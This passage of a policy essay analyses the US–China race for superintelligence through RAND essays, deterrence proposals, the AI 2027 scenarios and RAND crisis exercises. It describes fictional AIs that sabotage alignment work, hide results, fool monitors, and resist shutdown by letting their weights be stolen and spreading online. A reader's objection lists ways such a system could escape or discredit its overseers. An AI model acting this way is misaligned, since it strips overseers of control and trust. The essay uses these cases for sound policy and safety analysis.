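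Theft could also shorten a lead. In his essay for the RAND collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, noted that leading companies were years away from reliable protection against sophisticated state hackers. Yet they expected, he wrote, to build extremely capable systems within months or years. A government that stole a model would mainly lack the computing power to adapt it and run it at scale, so an advantage in chips could outlast an advantage in models. If the stolen model was misaligned, the thief would acquire its faults too, perhaps without the test results that had worried its developer.

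### Whether the rival would race anyway

Nobody can be sure that China has no secret project to build superintelligence. Satellite images can reveal missile silos, but much of the progress in AI lies in code and data that outsiders cannot see. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, explains that states in this position tend to assume the worst. An advocate of racing can add that racing unnecessarily would be the smaller mistake. The United States would have spent money and taken risks that it could have avoided, whereas if it held back while China raced, the loss could be permanent.

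That argument assumes that American conduct does not affect what China does. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear to be racing, at least in public, but might feel compelled to if it believed the United States was. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. The industry could still be right, but officials should want evidence from outside the companies that would gain from a race.

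China might also compete without trying to finish first. Participants in a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) warned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller describes a "fast follower" strategy in which China lets American companies do the pioneering work, steals what it can and concentrates on applying the technology. Against such a rival, American acceleration would be partly self-defeating, because each advance would give China something new to copy. An American pause would slow China too, at least until China decided to do the pioneering work itself.

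### A rival's victory against the risks of speed

The strongest reason to fear a Chinese victory is that it might be irreversible. Aschenbrenner worried that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, since a government with it could watch and manipulate its whole population. Rendall and colleagues call this a reasonable fear. They add that an American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home, so an American victory would not by itself secure democracy.

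Even an official who considers Chinese dominance a catastrophe has to ask how much danger a race would add. Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers: being overtaken, provoking a war and losing control of AI.

The United States could take all the risks of racing and still come second, because at most one side can win and a race might prompt a rival to speed up when it would otherwise have moved more slowly.

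Racing could lead to war in several ways. It would speed up the automation of armed forces and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. It would also make the balance of power harder to judge, so both sides might enter a conflict expecting to win. A state that feared permanent inferiority might attack before its rival finished. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that last possibility, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and neither nuclear power would lightly bomb the other's data centres. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war.

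Loss of control becomes more likely if developers have less time to solve the alignment problem and move people from safety research to other work. Secrecy would also keep outside experts from examining the systems. Brundage found some evidence of competitive pressure in company policies. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they might relax their safeguards if competitors did so. If a system may be misaligned, the danger of losing control weakens the argument about Chinese dominance, because neither government would win if the system escaped.

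Kreps questions whether speed adds danger. She argues that great powers go to war less because of powerful weapons than because they misjudge rivals' capabilities and intentions. The United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, when each was deeply uncertain about the other. A long approach to AGI would create similar uncertainty. A faster one, with enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress, could make war less likely. Once built, AGI might also help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

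This is the best argument that haste could be safer, but it gives only limited support to an actual race. Kreps assumes that governments can observe test results and how much computing power developers use. She admits that a state that opened up alone could put itself at a disadvantage, and she rejects the idea of AGI as a secret weapon for whoever builds it first. A race would encourage the secrecy she wants to avoid. She also considers AI systems that make errors, but not ones that resist their operators. If a system were misaligned, shortening the period of uncertainty between governments would also leave less time to find the fault.

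Rendall and colleagues do not estimate how much racing would increase each danger, so they cannot show that racing is the worse choice for someone who considers loss of control very unlikely. They do show that an official has to weigh a Chinese victory against all three dangers. In some cases, speed also makes a Chinese victory more likely.

### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner's answer to the alignment problem was that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the leading project could slow down at the critical moment and put more effort into alignment, and that Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The argument has some merit, since in two of the formal models a clear leader could rationally hold back even while its rival raced.

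But even officials who know they have a lead may not know how long they can safely pause. Suppose that intelligence agencies put the American lead at six months, give or take three, and engineers expect a repair to take anywhere from two months to a year. These figures are invented, but uncertainty of this kind is likely. Officials could pause for three months with some confidence. If the engineers had not finished by then, officials would have to decide again whether to wait, with the rival closer and the arguments for racing more urgent. Theft could also mean that the lead had been smaller than they thought from the start.

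Racing can also reduce the time for safety research that a lead is supposed to provide. If a project gains three months on its rival by cutting six months of safety research, it will have a longer lead but be less ready to make its system safe.

Political leaders would also have to want to stop. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about alignment. They quote the President's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who believes that will find it hard to give up part of a lead because of a disputed test result. The plan also requires China to watch the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then to accept American terms.

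Commercial AI developers spent less time on testing as their systems became more capable, which is a small piece of evidence about the effects of competition. Brundage notes that developers sometimes held finished models for many months around 2023, but by 2025 typically reported external testing that lasted from a few days to a few weeks. Better procedures may explain some of the change. He thinks competition explains some of it too, because developers kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found. A company under pressure is different from a government, though, and a fault in a chatbot is easier to tolerate than one in a superintelligence.

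A government that planned to use its lead for safety work could make the promise more believable by deciding in advance which findings would trigger a pause, how long it would last and who could end it. Other safety work doesn't require a lead. Rendall and colleagues propose that the United States share its solutions to alignment problems, since no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing is harder when a safety technique also makes a model more useful, because the rival gains capability too.

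### The Manhattan Trap

The objections so far address the beliefs behind racing one at a time. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that these same beliefs imply a race would be self-defeating. It assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their own survival first. An advocate of racing is likely to accept both assumptions.

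If a superintelligence could defeat any army, and states know this, racing to build one would put at risk the national survival and democracy that officials want to protect. A state losing the race would have a strong reason to attack before the winner finished, and the risk of war would grow with the military advantage at stake. The danger from a loss of control would grow too, because its makers would find it very hard to contain a system that powerful. Whoever did control it might be able to ignore courts, elections and the legislature.

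Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, as in the coordination game in RAND's model, each state prefers that both hold back and races only if it fears that the other will. Katzke and Futerman regard cooperation as achievable because reassurance and verification can solve a trust dilemma.

The argument is strongest against people who expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage. It is weaker against someone who expects a large but limited gain, because the rival has less reason to start a war and the winner may have less power to abuse, yet the gain might still be worth competing for. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, there is less reason to attack but also much less reason to race. An advocate of racing therefore has to argue that the gain would be large enough to justify the danger but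 not so large that it would provoke a desperate response.

A trust dilemma is also not enough to produce cooperation. Katzke and Futerman give both governments a reason to seek an agreement, but each would still need grounds to believe that the other had accepted the same reasoning.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

If states are likely to attack a rival that is about to win, they might use the threat of attack to prevent a race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction. It is meant to work as follows:

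1. One state tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence.
2. Its rival sees two possible outcomes. The state may lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate the rival.
3. The rival considers both outcomes threats to its survival, so it disables the project. Its methods could range from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres.
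4. Each state expects this response, so neither makes the attempt.

The proposal has the advantage of not requiring the two governments to trust each other or agree about misalignment, since fear of domination is enough. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also use it to argue against an American Manhattan Project for AI, which they expect would typically lead to extreme escalation. In one scenario they describe, the project outpaces China, avoids sabotage and stays under control, yet produces neither superintelligence nor a superweapon, and the confrontation still escalates.

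In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that intelligence about another country's AI progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Even with perfect intelligence, officials would need to know what to look for, and there may be no event on the way to superintelligence as unmistakable as a nuclear test. A state could attack an ordinary commercial project if it sets its red line too early, or wait so long that its rival already has a system that can stop the attack.

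Mazarr calls the threat not credible mainly because, without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory. A supporter could reply that covert interference with a few important training runs might cause enough delay. But Rendall and colleagues note that it is unclear whether such attacks would work. Secrecy also weakens the threat, because a developer whose training run fails may blame its own engineers, and a government that does not know it was attacked will not be deterred by the attack.

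The most serious objection to MAIM is that it could cause escalation. Nuclear deterrence rests on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, so neither has to strike first. MAIM requires states to strike first, when the rival has only made progress on AI. Each would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough, with little time to check whether an alarm was false. Mazarr and his colleagues warned that this could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

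The threat of attack would also affect how officials handled a suspect system of their own. They might stop it quickly and invite inspection, to show that no attack was necessary. Or they might hide the problem, because reporting misalignment would give Beijing one of the reasons for attacking that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe.

Brundage distinguishes a pre-emptive strike from a coalition's threat to use force against states that break agreed safety standards. With agreed standards, everyone would know beforehand what counts as a violation, which would supply the missing red line. But governments would first have to agree on the standards and on a way to check compliance.

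### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller share the fear of an all-out race, but their AGI Rideout strategy would make the United States less dependent on who wins it. They draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their priority is to avoid strategic disaster however the technology develops, and to leave American leaders as many options as possible once advanced AI exists. Their resilience measures would make second place less damaging and the American AI industry a less tempting target.

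This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on each side's AI projects remaining vulnerable. A country that protected its data centres well enough to survive sabotage would also remove the threat that was supposed to restrain it. Its rival might then see the protection as preparation for a bid for dominance. Mazarr tries to address this problem in his own similar proposal, Resilient Equilibrium. He would combine hidden, dispersed and better-defended AI facilities with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. He would also have Washington keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind, so his plan reduces but does not remove the pressure to race.

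Resilience might bring a competitive advantage as well. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares the invention of AGI to a sprint and its use across the economy to a marathon. The benefits arrive over years, and accidents, misuse and disruption reduce them. A country that invented AGI second but suffered fewer damaging failures could overtake the first. Jackson illustrates this with hypothetical futures but does not estimate how likely they are. If inventing AGI gave the first country a decisive weapon, the second might never have the chance to catch up.

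These strategies protect the country less against its own misaligned system than against a rival. Backup power, stronger cybersecurity and emergency planning would limit the damage from many AI accidents, but a superintelligence working against people could adapt to them. Some forms of resilience could even make matters worse. Spreading AI systems across many protected sites makes them harder for China to disable, but it could also make them harder for their American operators to shut down.

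## Written scenarios of the decision

Plans to use a lead in AI to work on safety, or to deter a rival by threatening its data centres, leave out what happens from month to month. A written scenario has to supply that detail, which can reveal that a plan depends on something nobody has arranged, such as a way to switch off an AI system that runs its own company's security. The detail also makes a scenario more convincing than it should be. If a story has six steps, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before, the chance that all six happen is only about 26 percent.

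The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), describes almost the same choice as the one these officials face. A committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using a system that may be misaligned, and the text then splits into two endings. The writers, who belong to a non-profit research group called the AI Futures Project, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They present the work as a forecast, not a recommendation. They chose 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year for AGI, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

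### How the decision reaches the committee

AI 2027 is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows officials Agent-2, a model that can hack nearly as well as the best humans. A staffer gives the President options ranging from business as usual to nationalisation. The President takes the advice of technology executives and only adds security requirements to the company's defence contract, but China still steals the model.

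In Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario, about 250 people know what OpenBrain's best systems can do. Fifty are officials, including 15 in the White House and five at the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't expect Congress or the courts to stop the company, because both are too slow, too poorly informed, and too divided or deferential to the President.

AI 2027 describes a fictional White House that, by August 2027, has plans to take computing power from American companies other than OpenBrain, the leading AI developer, and has asked the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI escapes control. Intelligence officials mainly fear that it would ally with a foreign adversary. Nobody knows how to prevent this, but the government and OpenBrain agree to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres.

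In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its 300,000 copies achieve about a year's worth of ordinary progress in algorithms every week. It also handles the company's cybersecurity. Researchers then find three reasons to suspect it:

- When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better at some alignment tasks. This suggests that Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage that work.
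- Probes, which are tools for reading patterns in a model's internal activity, keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover. They also produce false alarms.
- Experiments on models that researchers deliberately made deceptive show that the company's methods could not reliably find or remove such a fault. They do not show that Agent-4 has it.

OpenBrain's leaders hesitate to stop because DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of several government employees and the company's leadership. The 6–4 vote implies ten members, but Kokotajlo and colleagues do not name them or say how the officials voted.

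The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4, because the entire project now depends on a system that may be working against it. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would sacrifice the American lead unless the government sabotaged DeepCent, probably with physical strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training and better monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed.

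The committee members dismiss a treaty as unlikely, though their government has barely explored one. China had already approached American diplomats about arms control in August, without success, and it joined the calls for a pause in October. A real committee would need someone present who could report what Beijing had offered.

### The two endings

In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the memory that its copies share, so that they have to communicate in written English. It then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who question isolated versions of Agent-4 from different weeks about the same past work. The versions contradict one another, and the researchers discover that Agent-4 had been hiding its results so that it could give its successor its own goals. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

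The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can check. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and DeepCent begins to catch up. In November, to protect the lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's share. DeepCent has still caught up by December.

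China fears that OpenBrain's extra computing power will soon give the United States a lead that China can't close. It wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss several kinds of agreement but reach none, because neither government wants to be seen giving in. In February 2028 the President chooses to race again. Superintelligence arrives in April, about four months later than in the other ending. The American AI is aligned and negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart, which is misaligned and betrays its own government. People survive and grow rich, although the few who control the AI might still use it to end democracy.

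In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is very good at judging what evidence would alarm the committee, and makes sure its members never see any. DeepCent falls three months behind, and China's leader, who now fears misalignment too, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials and gains influence over the armed forces. By 2030 the AIs no longer need people, and they kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

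### What the outcomes depend on

If two members changed their minds, one vote would become the other. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention public pressure as a reason for slowing, but the leak and the protests happen before the story splits, so they are the same in both endings. They wrote the race ending first, as the most plausible continuation, and then added a more hopeful one. The close votes are therefore a device for comparing two policies, not evidence of how often a real committee would choose either.

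The slowdown succeeds partly because Agent-4 is in fact misaligned. Readers learn this before the committee meets, so they can see that stopping Agent-4 is right. If Agent-4 had been harmless, the same vote would have given up the United States' lead and brought China closer to war for no benefit. Neither ending includes that case, although an official who had only the memo could not rule it out.

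The slowdown also succeeds because the technical work goes well. Researchers prove the deception within weeks and have an aligned system by January, about three months after the vote. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that this ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. If the repair had taken a year, DeepCent could have ended up ahead.

A third condition is American superiority in chips. OpenBrain loses its whole lead within about two months and later regains it only because it has taken over its competitors' computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that this takeover would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the other companies' chief executives resisted. A government that hopes to use up its lead on safety work may therefore need a reserve of computing power and the legal authority to use it quickly.

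When algorithms improve at 50 times the normal rate, a two-month pause gives up about eight years of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the later stages could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they describe. At the slower pace, officials would have more time to investigate, and a two-month pause would give up much less progress.

The most useful lesson for a government may be to investigate a suspect AI before deciding whether to slow down. In the scenario, OpenBrain settles whether its AI is misaligned by cutting the copies off from one another and letting outside experts question them, but it does this only after the vote to slow down. It could have done so for a week or two before the vote, with much less disruption than a shutdown. Nobody in the scenario has written a rule for when to isolate a system, but officials could decide in advance that a certain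 level of suspicion is enough, and require stronger evidence before stopping the system for good.

### Whether the system would let them decide

One reader raised a serious objection online, asking why Agent-4, which is extremely capable and runs the company's cybersecurity, lets the committee restrict it.

One of the scenario's writers gave several answers to this objection. Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at office politics. If it could persuade the committee to trust it, events would follow the race ending, so the objection may only mean that the slowdown ending is less likely. The committee might also decide without Agent-4's knowledge and lock its memory before it could react. An earlier escape attempt would have been very risky for Agent-4.

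The reader still objected that locking the memory would take planning and testing, which would be hard to hide from the system responsible for security. The reader added that Agent-4 could have prepared a hidden way out, let a competitor steal a copy of it, or discredited the committee's more cautious members by leaking their misconduct. The writer found these strategies plausible but doubted that all of them were low-risk. Nobody had tried them in the team's exercises, perhaps for lack of imagination, and the writer called the objection the best the team had received so far.

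Human players can only try what humans think of, so the absence of such strategies from the exercises is weak evidence that a real system would not use them. If the objection is right, a committee can't assume that its own deliberations are free of the system's influence. Its members would need computers, communications and advisers that the suspect system could not reach. They would also have to stop asking that system for advice, which would be difficult once their departments relied on it.

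### Several companies and a system that escapes

In a later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Agent-4 uses one of the strategies the reader suggested. The scenario came out of a research training programme, with help from Kokotajlo, Lifland and the rest of the AI Futures Project. It keeps the timeline of the original scenario but gives OpenBrain two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. It also assumes that the government reacts somewhat more competently and that alignment is slightly easier.

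The government has more warning this time. In mid-2027, one of NeuroMorph's models removes a safety check while updating a hospital network's medication software, and four patients die. The company's records show that the model had identified the risk and had not reported it to the engineers. Congress then requires developers to give the Department of Energy the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of their frontier models for national security tests. It also provides $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

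When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the President orders OpenBrain's and Elaris's systems to test each other. In a week, the systems carry out hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to devise. But Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts suspicion on Elaris's system, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. They still conclude that more training probably couldn't repair a system that was actively working against its developers. The White House decides it cannot let a system run if it is "more likely than not to be misaligned", and the President orders OpenBrain to shut down every copy of Agent-4.

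The order comes too late, because Agent-4 had expected it and had already let Chinese hackers steal its weights without anyone in Washington noticing. At DeepCent it allied with the company's own misaligned AI and helped improve it. By November the United States is behind China for the first time. Agent-4 then spreads its weights across the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments, claiming that Washington shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. The story ends with a settlement that leaves the Earth to people and gives the two AIs most of the resources in space.

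A shutdown order reaches only the copies that government officials know about, so they would have to look for stolen copies both before and after giving it. They could also badly misjudge the rival's position. American officials believed that DeepCent was months behind, so they misjudged what they would lose by stopping Agent-4.

Close domestic competition lets the government stop OpenBrain's system and still have another that is nearly as capable, whereas in *AI 2027* it has to fall back on a weaker one. But Elaris's system helps to judge a competitor's, and Elaris later receives most of OpenBrain's computing power. A real government would need a tester with less to gain from the result.

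The White House's standard of proof also seems lax when a mistake could be irreversible. The standard is "more likely than not," the usual test in a civil lawsuit, so a system with a 40 percent chance of being misaligned would not be stopped. A much lower standard would stop more systems that are harmless, and officials worried about China would resist it. The scenario does at least have officials state a threshold, which the committee in *AI 2027* never does.

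Readers have disagreed about how the government would behave. One reader expected AI companies to capture the government, because officials would still not consider AI important enough to resist. The scenario's author thought the hospital deaths, job losses and growing awareness of what AI could do would rouse the public and the government. Neither story can settle this, and exercises with real officials provide somewhat better evidence, although the crisis in them is still invented.

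### A worldwide halt and a planned delay

In "The Corked Bottle", one of eight possible AGI futures that RAND published in 2025, a large malfunction leads to a worldwide halt. A disaster that every government can see would remove much of the uncertainty that divides the committee in *AI 2027*, and would give rivals the same reason to stop at the same time. But a misaligned system that hides its intentions might cause no visible disaster until people could no longer stop it, so a government that waited for a disaster might never get a useful warning.

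The AI Futures Project has since proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 in *AI 2040: Plan A*, Axios' *First look* reported in July 2026. The group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but believes that slowing it down would give the world time to prepare. The proposed delay is far more ambitious than the slowdown in *AI 2027*, which lasts about four months and ends in another race. A delay of more than a decade would outlast any lead the United States is likely to have, so Washington could not achieve it just by stopping its own companies.

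## How officials decided in crisis exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people who have done the relevant jobs, or might have to do them, play decision-makers in an invented crisis. Unlike a written scenario, where the writers decide what every character does, an exercise leaves some decisions to the participants, who can misread the evidence, quarrel or reject every option they are given. Much of the published evidence on how officials might handle an AGI crisis comes from a RAND series called "Day After AGI".

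### The "Day After" method

RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how researchers adapted the "Day After" format from studying nuclear proliferation to studying attacks on information systems. The AGI version takes two hours and requires no preparation. Ten to 16 players usually sit as the Principals Committee. Each represents a department's interests but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has run it. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

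According to Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, an exercise runs in this order:

1. An expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis, and answers their questions.
2. The players discuss what the events mean for national security, consider courses of action that their fictional staffs have drafted, and recommend a response to the President.
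3. The expert describes what has happened since, which is usually worse.
4. The players make new recommendations and look back at their earlier ones. In some runs they also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis.

Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario. They look for the issues that players' judgments depended on, the capabilities players wanted, and the plans, or "playbooks", that players wished someone had written.

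Rich Girven of RAND reported in October 2025 that his team had run 52 exercises over the previous year, covering nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. By 2026 the number of exercises was in the hundreds, according to the web page of RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

Girven described the aim as preparedness, not prediction. Smith and colleagues think the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the United States to manage mainly with policies made in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises instead, so they want to learn beforehand what officials would need in a crisis.

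### Falling behind China or losing control

In the Two Moonshots scenario, players learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asks for direct government support because its system has passed a performance threshold that the company claims represents AGI. Predd and colleagues report on six runs.

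Players had to decide how far to believe claims about AI progress. A $200 billion budget does not make a 12-month deadline realistic, and a company that wants public support has a reason to call its product AGI. Players wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly and to judge whether being first would bring a lasting or a brief advantage.

The players then disagreed about which danger mattered more. Those who stressed safety favoured an entente with China. Others, who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity, recommended speeding up American development or countering China's. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage were also more willing to consider measures that might help American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

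Players given the same briefing reached opposite conclusions, much as the formal models would lead us to expect if they valued the outcomes differently. RAND's takeaways include what each kind of player recommended but not how many of each kind there were, so they don't show which view would win in a real committee.

Measures to speed up AI development were also easier to describe than measures to slow it down. Players often proposed more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they identified ways to give AI companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. A president could begin most of these without China's agreement. An entente would require that agreement, and no one in the room could speak for China.

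The scenario leaves out much of what makes the decision hard. It states that China is racing, so players could not test the argument that American restraint might keep China from racing. The scenario's outline also gives no indication that the American system is misaligned, so players who emphasised safety probably brought that concern with them. A cabinet secretary who had never thought about misalignment might not have raised it.

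In another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, China already seems to have gained an advantage. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* summarises RAND's account of six sessions in 2025 with RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials. In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which can find and repair weaknesses in software. As China deploys it, American spies begin to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications, and others disrupt Taiwan as a typhoon approaches.

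Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Others suggested stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it", because they feared a permanent shift in the balance of power. Yet the players had little reliable information about what LING MAO could do, and they did not know how far comparable American models had progressed, although American companies could have told them.

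This result gives some support to the premise of mutual assured AI malfunction, that a government would consider sabotaging a rival that was pulling ahead. It also supports Mazarr's objection that the government would know too little to do so safely. The players were responding to their own deadline, since each week of waiting would leave them fewer ways into Chinese networks. A government in that position may attack because it is losing its means of attack, even if the rival has not crossed any particular threshold.

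Misalignment makes sabotage even riskier. The attacks in Cyber Surprise may have come from an AI that had escaped its operators' control. If that AI was LING MAO, American sabotage might disrupt China's own attempt to contain it.

Officials might disagree about speed because of concerns about jobs as well as rivalry with China. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining or unemployment programmes could respond. They thought adopting AI quickly to keep pace with China could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down could leave the United States behind economically and geopolitically, and they found no easy answer. A president considering a pause over a disputed alignment test might therefore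 find allies who cared mainly about jobs, and who might want the pause to continue after engineers had repaired the system.

### The attribution problem

The central difficulty in the Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025, was attribution, or working out who or what caused an attack. The players first learn of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The government cannot tell who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, intelligence agencies confirm that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and are taking over factories. They have not communicated with anyone, and nobody knows what they want.

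In the first turn, players wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. The last column of this table adds the possible consequences of a mistake.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | Likely cost if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | A confrontation with a country whose help may be necessary |
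| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China | Lost time, and perhaps a coalition that includes the attacker |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading | A hostile government learns where American networks are weak |

Officials could not combine the responses to China and to a rogue AI, because they would have to ask Beijing to share information about its networks while American forces mobilised against it. If they sent a few ships and cautiously offered talks, the ships might lead Beijing to refuse, and the offer might weaken the ships' deterrent effect.

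Officials should also weigh how much harm each possible mistake would do, not just which attacker is most likely. Suppose that mobilising against China when it is innocent would do twice as much harm as seeking its help when it is guilty. Officials should then mobilise only if they are more than two-thirds sure that China is responsible. If seeking help from a guilty China would instead do twice as much harm as mobilising against an innocent one, they should mobilise once they are more than one-third sure. Two officials who weigh these harms differently could therefore accept the same 50 percent estimate from the intelligence agencies and recommend opposite actions.

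Players asked for ways to find out who had made or owned the AI agents and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Knowing who made an agent would not show whether an attack was deliberate. Investigators might correctly trace the agent to a Chinese developer but wrongly conclude that Beijing had ordered the attack. Beijing's denial would be little help, since it would deny giving the order either way. If the agents came from an American company, Washington would have to convince Beijing that they were out of control, but might hesitate to admit this for fear of retaliation.

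Uncertainty about the attacker gave players a reason to wait, but they also did not know whether more attacks were coming, which pushed them towards quick action. They said the possibility of further attacks would incline them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures.

The exercise may be easier for officials than a real crisis, because they get confirmation after a week. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which players struggled to identify the attacker and choose a response in time. In that scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI safety and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Protest, foreign influence and sabotage become hard to tell apart. During such a campaign, officials might dismiss a genuine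 warning about a misaligned system as Chinese propaganda.

### What players wanted whatever the cause

Players in the Robot Insurgency exercises also looked for "no-regret" actions, which would be worth taking whoever was responsible:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military systems such as command networks
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
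- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

These actions leave more choices open than mobilising against China does, but they are not quite "no-regret". Beijing could read a sudden effort to protect American command networks as preparation for war, and isolating a data centre would cut off its customers. If a suspect system had not escaped, it would also make sense to secure its weights, separate its copies and cut it off from the internet, whether the cause was misalignment, tampering or a false alarm.

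Players doubted that the government could carry out even the first steps of a larger response. In all four runs they wanted to shut down infected machines, but they did not know which machines were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. The government would need to know which machines were in use across the country and then work with the companies that made and operated them, some of them foreign. Some players wanted hardware off switches, since an attacker that controlled the software might disable a software switch. In two runs, players worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

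Players used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors to decide which infrastructure to disconnect first. Officials can use such a list to see that water is important, but not to identify a treatment plant that is about to fail.

Officials also lacked a way to study the agents quickly. Private companies had much of the relevant expertise, and the government would depend on the owners of affected networks to learn what the agents were doing. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the telecommunications system, so officials might have no trustworthy way to call the companies they needed. A plan for getting outside experts into the Situation Room would have to account for compromised communications.

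All four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a rogue AI. They wanted a back channel to Beijing about this threat before a crisis, so that each side would already know whom to contact and what the other meant by "loss of control." They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the emergency. These aims are compatible if officials prepare for both in advance. A hotline would be harder to trust if it were first used during a military alert.

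Players disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines as a form of civil defence, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Players were just as unsure how to counterattack the agents. Their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which could destroy much of the electronic infrastructure that officials were trying to save.

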